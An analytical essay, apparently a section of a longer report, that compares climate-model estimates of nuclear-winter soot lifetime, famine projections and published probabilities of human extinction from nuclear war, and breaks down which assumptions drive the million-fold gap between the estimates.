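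The Australian fires of 2019–20 were a larger test. Satellites tracked smoke as it rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and some isolated pockets reached 35 km. Self-lofting can therefore carry smoke far above the height at which a fire leaves it.

The National Academies used the same fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. The fires emitted about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, and roughly 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere, with large errors on both figures. The Academies drew many random values from those error ranges and got an average share of 28 per cent, plus or minus 27. This is higher than the 15 per cent found by dividing the two central figures, because draws with very low emissions produce very large shares. The estimate covers months of burning, including many fires that never produced a thundercloud, so the share for the most intense week was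 probably higher.

Forest smoke is an imperfect stand-in for city smoke, mainly because it contains little soot. The observed rise of the Australian plume fits a soot content of about 2.5 per cent, with organic material making up most of the rest. That amounts to roughly 0.025 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, or 1/200 of the 5 Tg in the nuclear simulations. According to the National Academies, most of the plume stayed below 22 km and warmed the air there by less than 4°C. Simulations with pure soot, by contrast, heat parts of the stratosphere by up to 80°C.

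Smoke from a city would probably contain more soot than forest smoke and so rise faster. A city set alight by a nuclear explosion would also burn over a wide area at once, so the centre of its plume would mix less with the surrounding air than smoke from the long, narrow front of a wildfire. For both reasons, wildfires may understate the danger. But the best-documented wildfire plumes are the ones that reached the stratosphere, and the Los Alamos team regards them as exceptional. Nobody knows how much soot the smoke from a modern city would contain after a nuclear explosion. Several simulations have treated the smoke as pure soot, which gives the fastest possible rise.

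### Why models disagree about the lifetime of soot

Modellers describe how long soot stays up by its e-folding time, the time in which the amount aloft falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. If 5 Tg were in the stratosphere at the start, an e-folding time of 8.7 years would leave 2.8 Tg after five years, while one of 2.5 years would leave 0.7 Tg. The National Academies find that each teragram reduces sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, so the loss after five years would be 7.6 watts per square metre in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

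Two recent studies use models that were not part of the dispute between the two groups. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a war at the Ukraine-Russia border. They placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the stratosphere, so they did not test whether soot would get there. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and the climate effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026).

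The other study is a preprint by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025). It uses the Canadian Earth System Model to simulate the release of between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia.

| Study | Soot released | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | 5 Tg | e-folding time of 8.7 years |
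| Earlier studies, as Mills and colleagues summarise them | various | e-folding time of 4 to 6.5 years |
| Wagman and colleagues | 5 Tg | e-folding time of 2 to 3 years |
| *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* | 5 Tg | climate effects for about 6 years |
| Cheung and colleagues | 12 to 24 Tg | e-folding time of 3.3 to 3.7 years above about 15 km |

Volcanoes provide a rough check. Sulphate particles from tropical eruptions have an e-folding time of about two years. They mostly reflect sunlight, so they don't heat the air and lift themselves as soot does. Soot probably lasts longer, but the volcanic record can't show how much longer.

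Part of the disagreement comes from structural uncertainty, since the models extend to different heights. The model that Mills and colleagues used reaches far above the stratosphere, so heated soot can climb to levels from which it takes years to return. The Canadian model ends near the top of the stratosphere, at about 48 km, and represents the layers below that only coarsely. Cheung and colleagues point to a Norwegian model with an even lower ceiling. With the same 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan, that model produced the strongest heating after four months, at about 20 km, whereas the simulation by Mills and colleagues produced it at the beginning, above 48 km.

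Soot particles collide and stick together, and larger clumps fall faster. Organic material in the smoke encourages this clumping, so soot tends to stay aloft longer in simulations that leave that material out. Air rises through the stratosphere in the tropics and sinks at high latitudes, so soot from India is more likely to stay up for long than soot from Russia.

The model family used by Mills and colleagues would keep soot in the stratosphere too long if it moved air through too slowly. This explanation for the long lifetimes looks less likely because, when researchers compared one version of the model with observations, they found that in many regions it replaced stratospheric air faster than the real atmosphere does.

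### A nuclear winter that starts with a warm summer

In the Canadian simulations, the soot enters the air during the first week of January, at about the same heights as in the study by Mills and colleagues. The world cools at once. In the runs with 20 Tg, some continental regions are about 8°C colder than normal in January and February. By the following summer, however, some land areas are warmer than normal, by 3 to 5°C around Tibet, 2 to 3°C in western North America and 1 to 2°C in northern Africa. The cooling then returns and persists.

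The first summer is warmest with the least soot. With 12 Tg, the average global temperature that summer is 0.4°C above normal, while with 24 Tg it is 0.1°C below. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the world is 0.2°C cooler than normal with 12 Tg and 0.6°C cooler with 24 Tg. Rainfall declines throughout, including during the warm first summer.

Cheung and colleagues suggest that the hot, sooty air radiates heat down to the ground. This warm layer also suppresses the turbulence that normally carries heat away from the surface. This warming occurs mainly over dry regions with little cropland, so it would be unlikely to save harvests. It might also encourage wildfires.

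The soot's short life matters more for the wider dispute. More than two-thirds disappears within the first year, whereas earlier simulations with 5 or 150 Tg lost less than a third in that time. A 12 Tg release in one model can therefore leave less long-lived soot than a 5 Tg release in another. In the smallest case, which releases 12 Tg, no more than 2.0 Tg is ever above about 15 km, while an earlier simulation that started with 5 Tg would still have at least 3.3 Tg aloft after a year.

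One likely reason is that Cheung and colleagues treated all the soot as water-attracting from the moment of release, which makes it easy for clouds and rain to remove. Fresh soot repels water, so this assumption probably shortens the soot's lifetime in the model.

Robock, of the Rutgers–Colorado group, publicly reviewed *Unexpected land-surface warming* on 8 December 2025 and asked for major revisions. He objected that the paper did not explain the warming, and suggested checking whether a weaker monsoon had reduced cloud cover, as happened after a past volcanic eruption. He also asked why the soot lasted so much less time than in previous work, for which he gave an e-folding time of 5 to 7 years.

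A second, anonymous reviewer doubted that heat from above could explain the warming, because the loss of sunlight was at least twice as large. The reviewer also noted that the results for 12, 16 and 24 Tg came from only three runs each, and thought the pattern might reflect the model's natural fluctuations.

The authors replied on 30 April 2026 that cloud cover had increased over the part of northern Africa that warmed, so a loss of clouds could not explain the warming. Extra water vapour, which traps heat, seemed a better explanation. They also said their soot e-folding time of three to four years lay within the published range of two to eight, though they accepted that the model's low ceiling might limit how far soot rises. That answer is only partly convincing, because the e-folding time describes the soot that reached the stratosphere, and their results differ more from earlier work in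 how much soot never got there.

Robock also asked why the team did not use 5, 15, 27 and 37 Tg, the amounts in an earlier study by Toon's group, so that others could compare the results directly. The team replied that it chose values around 20 Tg because a 1990 assessment gave that as the low end for a full-scale war between the superpowers' alliances. Until someone runs the same case in both models, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the amount of soot, the place and the season. The journal has closed the discussion, and as of 20 October 2026 its preprint page listed no final published version.

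## How do researchers get from cooling to famine, and from famine to extinction?

Famine studies mostly set aside the dispute about fires and start from an assumed mass of soot already high in the atmosphere. The largest commonly used amount is 150 Tg, which Toon's group calculated for a war in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode over cities, mainly in the United States, Russia and their allies.

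### A winter that lasts through the summer

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compared two climate models' simulations of 150 Tg of soot released over the two countries during one week in May. The older was a NASA model that Robock and others had used in 2007 to simulate the same war. The newer was the model Mills and colleagues had used, changed so that soot particles could stick together and grow.

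The soot therefore cleared faster in the newer model, with an e-folding time of 3.5 years against 4.6. But the newer model was 1 to 2°C colder from the second year to the fifth, partly because the clumped soot blocked more sunlight while it lasted. In both models, average global temperature fell by about 9°C at its lowest point. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder in the last ice age than it is now.

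For the first six months, only 30 to 40 per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground. In the newer model, global rainfall later fell by as much as 58 per cent, and the Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven years. Iowa had only one night without frost in the first two years. Russia's growing season shrank to less than 25 days, too short for any grain crop.

The agreement between the models is good evidence about how the climate would respond to 150 Tg of soot, but not about whether a war would produce that much.

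Coupe and colleagues also point out that this is much milder than the aftermath of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Simulations of that event use tens of thousands of teragrams of soot, and light falls far below 1 per cent of normal, the level at which photosynthesis in the ocean largely stops. After a nuclear war, even the darkest polar regions would keep a few per cent of their summer light, and most of the world would keep much more. Plants would still grow in many places, though poorly.

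### From harvests to people without food

In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, ran the simulated weather from six hypothetical nuclear wars through a crop model and a fishery model. The crop model covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. The team assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the average of those four, and that herds would shrink with their pasture and feed. It then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten the stored food.

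The team assumed that each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its inhabitants as possible and nothing to the rest. The last column of the table shows how many people would get nothing. All the figures assume that international food trade stops completely. The percentages are changes from the food supply in 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion inhabitants.

| Soot | Weapons | Calories available if farmers feed livestock as before | Calories available if half the livestock grain goes to people | People without food, with half the grain going to people |
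|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | −33% | −17% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | −42% | −28% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | −49% | −37% | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | −81% | −77% | 5.34 billion |

In the first row, the world has 14 per cent more food than before, yet 255 million people have none, because Xia's team assumed that international trade stops. The team also calculated what would happen if trade stopped in a year of normal harvests, and found that 5.2 per cent of the population, about 350 million people, could not be fed from their own country's production. The toll in the 5 Tg case therefore results mainly from the assumption about trade, since diverting grain from livestock more than makes up for what the cooling destroys.

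Trade matters even more in the middle of the table. If the world shared its food evenly, everyone would have enough at 5 Tg without any other change. At 16 Tg, everyone would have enough if households also halved their waste, and at 27 Tg if they wasted nothing. If people also ate all the grain now fed to animals, even the 47 Tg harvest would feed everyone. The same cooling can leave either 2.5 billion people or nobody without food, depending on what governments and households do.

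At 150 Tg, all these measures together would provide an average of only about 1,080 kilocalories per person a day. That would support about 57 per cent of the population at 1,911 kilocalories a day and leave some 2.9 billion people without food. Ending household waste while trade remains halted would lower the toll only from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

Xia's team left out some things that would reduce these numbers and others that would raise them. Farmers in the model don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and the population doesn't shrink, although the 150 Tg war kills 360 million people directly. On the other hand, the farmers never run short of irrigation water, fuel or fertiliser, and the crop model leaves out killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that would follow damage to the ozone layer.

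Crop models are a weak link because developers built most of them for the present climate or a warmer one. At 5 Tg, the only amount for which a comparison exists, Xia's model predicts a smaller loss than the average of six others. In February 2026, researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies food supply after catastrophes, were still running trials of plants grown under the light expected in a nuclear winter.

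### Whether people would adapt

ALLFED's researchers think Xia's death tolls apply to a world that fails to react. They have studied "resilient foods", which need little sunlight or tolerate cold. Seaweed grows fast in cool water. Paper mills could turn wood fibre into sugar, and bacteria that live on methane could supply protein. Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes towards the tropics.

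In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the 150 Tg case with and without global food trade. They concluded that fast, large-scale adaptation could prevent much of the famine, and possibly all of it, if trade continued. They used linear optimisation, which finds the best possible use of the available resources, so their result is an upper limit on what a well-coordinated world could achieve. Frightened governments would probably fall well short of it. Most of the team belongs to ALLFED, whose mission depends on such adaptation being worthwhile.

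There are strong reasons to expect trade to break down. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a network model of trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60 per cent of the world's calories. With 37 Tg of soot, many countries in the model lose 50 to 100 per cent of their imports. Russia and the United States are major exporters, and both lie in the latitudes that cool most. Governments might also ban exports before they had to, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007–08, when the threat to supplies was far smaller.

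Food production also relies on industry. One estimate is that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could reduce yields by up to 70 per cent, and part of this would add to the losses from cold. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

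The optimistic study of adaptation and the pessimistic study of trade conflict less than they seem to. Florian Jehn and David Denkenberger co-wrote both, and Xia co-wrote the trade study. All three broadly agree that the world could physically produce enough food. The main uncertainty is whether exporters would keep selling it, and no one has a good model of that. Adaptation and trade probably also depend on each other, because a government that knows how to replace a lost harvest has less reason to stop exporting food than one that expects famine within a year. If so, the most likely outcomes may be a fairly mild famine or an extreme one, and the average of the two would be less likely than either.

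### One climate scientist's estimate of extinction

In the worst row of the table, famine reduces the population by a factor of five, leaving about 1.4 billion people who still have food. Luke Oman, a climate scientist, thinks a population needs somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 members to sustain itself. Even reaching 5,000 would require a further reduction by a factor of more than 250,000, which no climate or crop model covers.

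In 2012 Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, noticed that philosophers had long discussed Derek Parfit's claim that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent of people, but hardly anyone had asked how likely a nuclear war was to kill everyone. He asked Oman, who had worked with Robock on the 2007 simulation of 150 Tg of soot. In the interview, *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), Oman put the chance that this much soot would reduce the human population to zero at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His estimate is conditional only on the soot, so it covers the last three factors of the causal chain together: ruined harvests, famine and the death of the last survivors.

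Oman reasoned from the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, about 70,000 years ago. He thought its effect on the climate might have been similar in size and duration to that of a nuclear war. Some signs suggest that the human population shrank severely around that time, but it survived. Eruptions on that scale must have happened many times over the past tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors, so the risk of extinction from any one of them is probably low. He expected survivors of a nuclear war to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little fuel or fertiliser.

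He treated the Southern Hemisphere as decisive, since extinction requires that people die out there too. He put the chance of a materially worse climate than after Toba at 20 to 30 per cent for the north, but only about 1 to 5 per cent for the south. If all the extinction risk comes from cases in which the south does worse than it did after Toba, his overall range implies roughly a 0.02 to 1 per cent chance of extinction in those cases.

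The comparison with Toba is fragile, as Oman said. Later studies suggested that the eruption cooled the climate less than he assumed. If this milder cooling nearly wiped people out, nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than he estimated. Humanity's long record of survival is also biased evidence, since only a species that survived can examine its own record. Oman had never made such an estimate before, and two colleagues he consulted offered only phrases such as "very low probability".

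Still, Oman's estimate deserves some weight because he helped produce one of the severe simulations. He assumed its 150 Tg of soot, so doubts about soot can't explain why his estimate is so low.

### One in a million

Vasco Grilo, a co-author of the adaptation study, gave an even lower figure in 2024. He put the chance of human extinction at one in a million if the world could not produce enough food, and used this as one input to a much lower total estimate. He counted the world as unable to produce enough only if the average supply would be below about 1,910 kilocalories a day even if people shared food equally, wasted nothing and ate all the edible livestock feed. He interpolated between the results of Xia's team and found that this would take about 84 Tg of soot.

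Grilo based the one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies an annual extinction risk of one in a million. A reader objected that this is an unconditional rate. It averages over all the years of a species' existence, most of them uneventful, while the estimate requires the risk in a year when most of the food is gone. The reader added that if the normal risk and the risk after a nuclear war were both one in a million, nuclear war would add no risk.

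Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than a random mammal species, and that only a severe food shortage would put them in a similar position. This answers the point about zero added risk, since the normal risk for humans would then be below one in a million. But it doesn't justify the one-in-a-million figure. Suppose a typical mammal species faces a catastrophic food shortage once in a thousand years, and that all extinctions happen during such shortages. The average risk would still be one in a million per year, but the risk in a year of shortage would be one in a thousand.

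Humans would surely do better than most mammals in that position, because they live on every continent, store food and can switch to new sources of it. How much better is a matter of judgement, and the lifespan of mammal species is little help in deciding. Grilo also said that his one-in-a-million figure would be orders of magnitude lower without an allowance for unknown dangers, so it is best read as his personal judgement.

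### Where people might hold out

The best argument for a low estimate is geographical, since most of the soot would start in the Northern Hemisphere and oceans moderate the cooling further south. In the 150 Tg simulation, Australia's main crops and sea fish supply 24 per cent more food than normal in the second year. This result depends on one crop, wheat, which would provide almost half of Australia's calories once trade stopped. The model's spring wheat grows well there in cooler weather. New Zealand also loses less food than most countries, and studies have looked at whether frost-resistant crops could feed its population.

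Inequality would also help some people survive. If the world had only 1,000 kilocalories of food a day per person and shared it equally, everyone would eventually starve, because a resting body needs about 1,145. If some people had enough and others had nothing, the first group would live. Equal sharing saves lives when there is nearly enough food, but in an extreme famine it could increase the risk of extinction.

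Sceptics of the refuge argument reply that New Zealand imports much of its fuel and medicine, and that large numbers of hungry people might arrive by sea. Survivors forced back to hunting and gathering might not relearn the skills in time. These are good reasons to expect terrible losses even in the safest countries. But extinction would require every refuge to fail, including small islands that few refugees could reach, and the worst of the cold would ease within about a decade. Something other than hunger would probably have to strike all the refuges.

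### The indirect routes

One possible route from famine to extinction is a pandemic. Shulman argues that in an all-out war, a state with a hidden biological weapons programme might release everything it had, just when the war had crippled other countries' defences against disease. A contagious pathogen could reach places that the famine spared. Grilo asked for evidence. Very little is public, though the Soviet Union did develop pandemic agents as strategic weapons.

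Shulman agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and puts the chance that it will do so by 2100 well below 0.1 per cent. He thinks most of the *existential* risk comes from other effects of a war. If a war destroyed the United States, its allies and Russia, a single surviving power might dominate the world, and its ruler might then be able to use powerful AI to make a dictatorship last indefinitely.

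Civilisation might also fail to recover. Max Daniel, another participant in these debates, pointed out that a permanent loss of industrial technology would leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. He thought such a loss fairly unlikely, but he was much less sure of this than he was that some people would survive a war.

Grilo considers both a global collapse and a failed recovery very improbable. He notes that the largest possible first strike, by Russia, could destroy at most about 3.4 per cent of the world's urban area. This is good evidence that a strike would not ruin every city, but weak evidence against collapse, because the worry is about what happens to the other 96.6 per cent when fuel, fertiliser and food imports stop arriving.

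Estimates of the indirect harm can be far larger than Oman's estimate of the chance of extinction. In work Denkenberger published in 2022, two models gave estimated losses of 7 and 24 per cent of the value of humanity's long-term future from a full-scale nuclear war. Even the lower figure is 700 times the top of Oman's range. Grilo thinks both figures are too high, and like Oman's, they rest on judgement.

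If they are anywhere near right, though, an estimate of existential catastrophe depends much less on soot than an estimate of extinction does. Shulman's route to a lasting dictatorship requires several great powers to be destroyed, and blast and fire could destroy them even if the Los Alamos team is right and the smoke never reaches the stratosphere.

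## How far apart are the published extinction estimates, and which step explains the gap?

Published estimates of the danger nuclear war poses to humanity's survival differ by a factor of millions, but they don't all estimate the same thing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. A 2022 forecasting tournament collected probabilities of extinction from experts and from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Grilo published his total in 2024.

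The latest contribution came in October 2026 from a commission on threats to health this century, convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its 37 members were experts in health, economics, security and technology, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). The commission saw "extinction potential" in two threats, nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable before 2100, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026).

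| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | existential catastrophe | next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | judgement |
| Superforecasters | extinction | by 2100 | 0.074% | median of 88 forecasts |
| Experts on nuclear risk | extinction | by 2100 | 0.55% | median of 13 forecasts |
| Experts on existential risk in general | extinction | by 2100 | 0.70% | median of 14 forecasts |
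| Shulman | extinction as a direct result | by 2100 | well below 0.1% | judgement |
| Grilo | extinction | a random year from 2025 to 2050 | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² | calculation |
| Oman | extinction, given 150 Tg of soot | not stated | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | judgement |
| Lancet Commission | extinction | by 2100 | "non-zero" | expert opinion and the 2022 forecasts |

### Which of these can share a scale

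Ord's estimate is not directly comparable with the others because it covers existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. He could accept Grilo's figure for extinction and still keep his own if he thought almost all the risk came from those other outcomes.

Oman's estimate can't be compared with the others either, since he gave no chance of a war that produces 150 Tg of soot.

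The Lancet Commission adds no independent evidence about the size of the risk. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's odds to the 2022 tournament, so averaging them with the superforecasters' estimates would count the same forecasts twice. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage in which the commission also cites superforecasters as its authority for calling nuclear war a possible cause of extinction. The commission does add a count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which is relevant to the likelihood of war, but that is only the first factor in the chain.

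The tournament's forecasts and Grilo's calculation can be compared. Both concern extinction, although the tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which is slightly easier to reach than zero. They differ in period, and a standard formula turns a probability P over n years into an average annual one:

annual probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 was 0.01 per cent. Spread over 28 years, that is about 1 in 280,000 a year. Nuclear risk experts gave 0.12 per cent, or 1 in 23,000 a year. Grilo's figure is 1 in 170 billion a year. The superforecasters' estimate is therefore about 600,000 times his, and the nuclear experts' is about 7 million times his.

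Extending these annual rates to 2100 would be wrong because the forecasters did not expect the risk to stay constant. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.001 per cent by 2030 but 0.074 per cent by 2100, which makes the average annual risk over the longer period nearly eight times as high. Yet their median forecast for the number of warheads worldwide in 2040 was 13,500, only 6 per cent more than in 2022. Grilo infers that they expected wars to become more frequent, escalation to become easier, or humanity to become less resilient, none of which depends on how cities burn.

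### Soot as a range

Most climate studies feed in a single amount of soot. A few analysts have instead tried to say how probable the different amounts are.

Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce (2018) started from a 2008 estimate by Toon's group, which comes to about 55 Tg of soot for fires in the United States and Russia. They gave the uncertain inputs ranges instead of single values, calculated the spread of results, and found an 80 per cent chance that the soot would be less than 55 Tg. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied the same kind of war, put that chance at 92 per cent. Her central estimate was 30 Tg, with a 90 per cent interval from 14 to 66 Tg.

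A number that looks like a central estimate can end up near the top of the range because small choices compound. Stan Pinsent, another researcher on global catastrophes, gives the example of an analyst who sets the fuel, the soot yield, the lofting and the share of soot that escapes rain each 50 per cent too high. Each choice might pass as reasonable caution by itself, but together they make the result too high by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

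The factor of 5 requires all four errors to be in the same direction. If they were independent, some would cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25. But the errors could well be correlated, because one team usually chooses all the inputs for one purpose, such as describing a worst case. Pinsent concedes that his own model may be biased in the opposite direction for the same reason.

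Rodriguez's work also shows how sensitive the probability of crossing a threshold can be to the soot estimate. She first estimated 20 Tg of soot, then revised this to 30 Tg. With 50 Tg as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter, the revision raised the chance of one from just under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

Both distributions cover only parameter uncertainty. Denkenberger and Pearce wrote before the Los Alamos study appeared. Rodriguez assumed that the existing research on nuclear winter was right, and warned that the expected harm could shrink substantially if it was wrong.

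### Pinsent's model

Pinsent tried to account for the dispute between the two research groups. The main input to his model is the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere after 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each. He took his high value, 5 Tg, from Toon's group. For the low value, he started with the 0.2 Tg of emitted soot from the Los Alamos work and reduced it to 0.0044 Tg because only part of the soot would reach the stratosphere.

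These two numbers became the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Pinsent cut off the tails because the uncapped distribution gave a 1 per cent chance that a hundred small bombs would produce more than 21 Tg, and he considered the resulting cooling infeasible.

To extend this to a war between great powers, he assumed that 13 to 30 of their larger warheads would produce as much soot as the 100 small ones. He also assumed that, on average, 30 per cent of the warheads would be aimed at cities and the rest at military targets, where there is less to burn. He then used the results of Xia's team to estimate the cooling.

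In this model, 20 per cent of wars with at least 100 detonations cool the land by 1°C or more, and 1 per cent cool it by 4°C or more. Cooling of 1°C is similar to what followed the great volcanic eruptions of 1257 and 1815. Pinsent puts the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations at around 10 per cent per century, so the chance of one that cools the land by at least 1°C is about 2 per cent per century.

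The result depends heavily on the low value. When Pinsent raised it from 0.0044 to 0.5 Tg and left the high value at 5 Tg, severe cooling became far more likely. That change moved the distribution's midpoint on a logarithmic scale from 0.15 Tg (√(0.0044 × 5)) to 1.6 Tg (√(0.5 × 5)). Restricting the original model to wars with more than 1,000 detonations had less effect, and the expected cooling remained modest.

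The value of 0.0044 Tg is uncertain. Grilo worked from the same Los Alamos papers and arrived at 0.047 Tg for the same 100 weapons, eleven times as much, and that difference matters a good deal to the answer. Pinsent and Grilo nearly agree on how much soot the fires emit. But Pinsent's figures imply that about 2 per cent of it reaches the stratosphere, while Grilo, who allowed for soot that keeps rising after the 40-minute fire simulation ends, estimated 21 per cent.

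Michael Hinge, who co-wrote the study on food system adaptation, objected to the design of Pinsent's model. He argued that a fire either becomes a firestorm or it doesn't, and that a smooth distribution between the two groups' figures describes neither case. He would rather estimate how many detonations would start firestorms and weight the soot accordingly. Pinsent agreed that firestorms are the key issue, but found no fair way to turn the evidence into a probability that they would occur.

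Hinge's approach is closer to the physics, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement. In the Los Alamos team's simulation of a suburb with rubble, 6.2 per cent of the soot was above 12 km after 40 minutes. When the team used 72 g/cm² of fuel and did produce a firestorm, the share was 6.4 per cent. So even if the groups agreed that a firestorm would form, they would still disagree about how it affects the smoke, at least until the Los Alamos team simulates one in moist air.

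### Two worked examples on a logarithmic scale

When an estimate is calculated by multiplying several inputs, a sensitivity analysis can measure each input's contribution to the gap between estimates in orders of magnitude, and these contributions add up to the whole gap.

The first example is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. One hundred fires each burn 13 km², and 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot. Only the fuel load and the share of soot that stays aloft differ:

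- High case, with 16 g/cm² of fuel and 80 per cent of the soot retained: 208 Tg × 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 3.3 Tg
- Low case, with 1 g/cm² of fuel and 6.2 per cent of the soot lofted: 13 Tg × 0.02 × 0.062 ≈ 0.016 Tg

The high case gives about 200 times as much soot as the low case. Fuel load and lofting contribute about equally to this difference, by factors of 16 and 13. Lowering these two parameters is enough to turn a serious disturbance of the climate into almost nothing.

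The example somewhat exaggerates the difference in lofting, because the 6.2 per cent includes only soot above 12 km after 40 minutes. With Grilo's 21 per cent, the low case would give 0.055 Tg, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 60. The example also assumes the two inputs are independent, although more fuel tends to make a fire hotter and send its smoke higher.

The second example, also an illustration, follows the chain to extinction. Let the chance of a nuclear war be 10 per cent. Suppose that analysts disagree on two things: whether 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent of such wars would produce severe soot, and whether the chance of extinction after severe soot is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The four combinations are:

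| | Extinction in 1 of 100 severe cases | Extinction in 1 of 100,000 severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe soot in 10% of wars | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Severe soot in 0.1% of wars | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by five orders of magnitude. Disagreement about soot accounts for two of these and the last step for the other three, so the estimates would still differ by a factor of 1,000 if physicists settled the soot question.

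The invented numbers determine the 2-to-3 split, of course. The published estimates have to show whether the real split is anything like it.

### How Grilo reached 1 in 170 billion

Grilo's calculation is the most useful one for this purpose, because he published every factor. His first estimate multiplies three of them:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

The first is the annual probability that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war. It comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance before 2050 at 29 per cent. Nuclear weapons have been used in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, which gives almost the same annual rate.

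The second factor is the chance that a war with at least one detonation leaves the world unable to produce enough food. Grilo estimated this by simulating a million wars. He again used Metaculus forecasts, which give a 39 per cent chance of more than 100 detonations if there is at least one, and an 11 per cent chance of more than 1,000. The other inputs were the share of weapons aimed at cities, the soot per kiloton, and the soot threshold of about 84 Tg that he had derived from the results of Xia's team. The soot exceeded this threshold in 4.22 per cent of the simulated wars.

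The third factor is his one-in-a-million chance of extinction after such a shortage.

Grilo then averaged this result with a second estimate, based on the death tolls of past wars. He fitted 111 statistical models to the historical record and estimated the annual probability of a war killing everyone at 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. He took the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) and got 5.93 × 10⁻¹². The averaging alone made his figure 93 times lower. The historical record is a weak guide here because it contains only one war in which nuclear weapons were used, and only two were used in it.

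Grilo derived one value for soot per kiloton from the Los Alamos group's work and one from the Toon group's, then fitted a distribution to both. The Toon value is 68 times the Los Alamos value, which makes the distribution so wide that its mean is slightly above the Toon value. So his low extinction estimate doesn't come from favoring Los Alamos on soot.

The choice between the two values would still greatly change his second factor. With his average warhead of 121 kilotons, a detonation over a city puts about 0.26 Tg of soot into the stratosphere using the Toon value and 0.004 Tg using the Los Alamos value. Reaching the threshold would take about 320 such detonations with the Toon value. With the Los Alamos value it would take about 22,000, and the world had only about 12,500 warheads, so nuclear war could not cause extinction this way if that value is right.

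If the Toon value is right, Grilo's estimate would rise, but not by much. Reaching the threshold would take more than 300 detonations, and his war forecasts give only a 39 per cent chance of more than 100. The second factor would therefore stay below 39 per cent, less than ten times its present value.

### What is left when the soot is settled

The same reasoning limits how much of the gap between Grilo's estimate and the forecasters' soot can explain. Because no probability exceeds 1, his 4.22 per cent could be too low by a factor of 24 at most, and that covers every doubt about fuel, firestorms, lofting, rain, cooling, harvests and the number of weapons used. His 29 per cent chance of a war by 2050 could be too low by a factor of 3.4 at most. The rest of the gap, beyond these two factors, must come from somewhere else.

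| Source of the difference from Grilo's estimate | Superforecasters | Experts on nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with past wars | × 93 | × 93 |
| Chance of a war by 2050 | at most × 3.4 | at most × 3.4 |
| Global food shortage, given a war | at most × 24 | at most × 24 |
| Extinction, given a shortage | at least × 80 | at least × 950 |
| Whole gap, to 2050 | × 600,000 | × 7 million |

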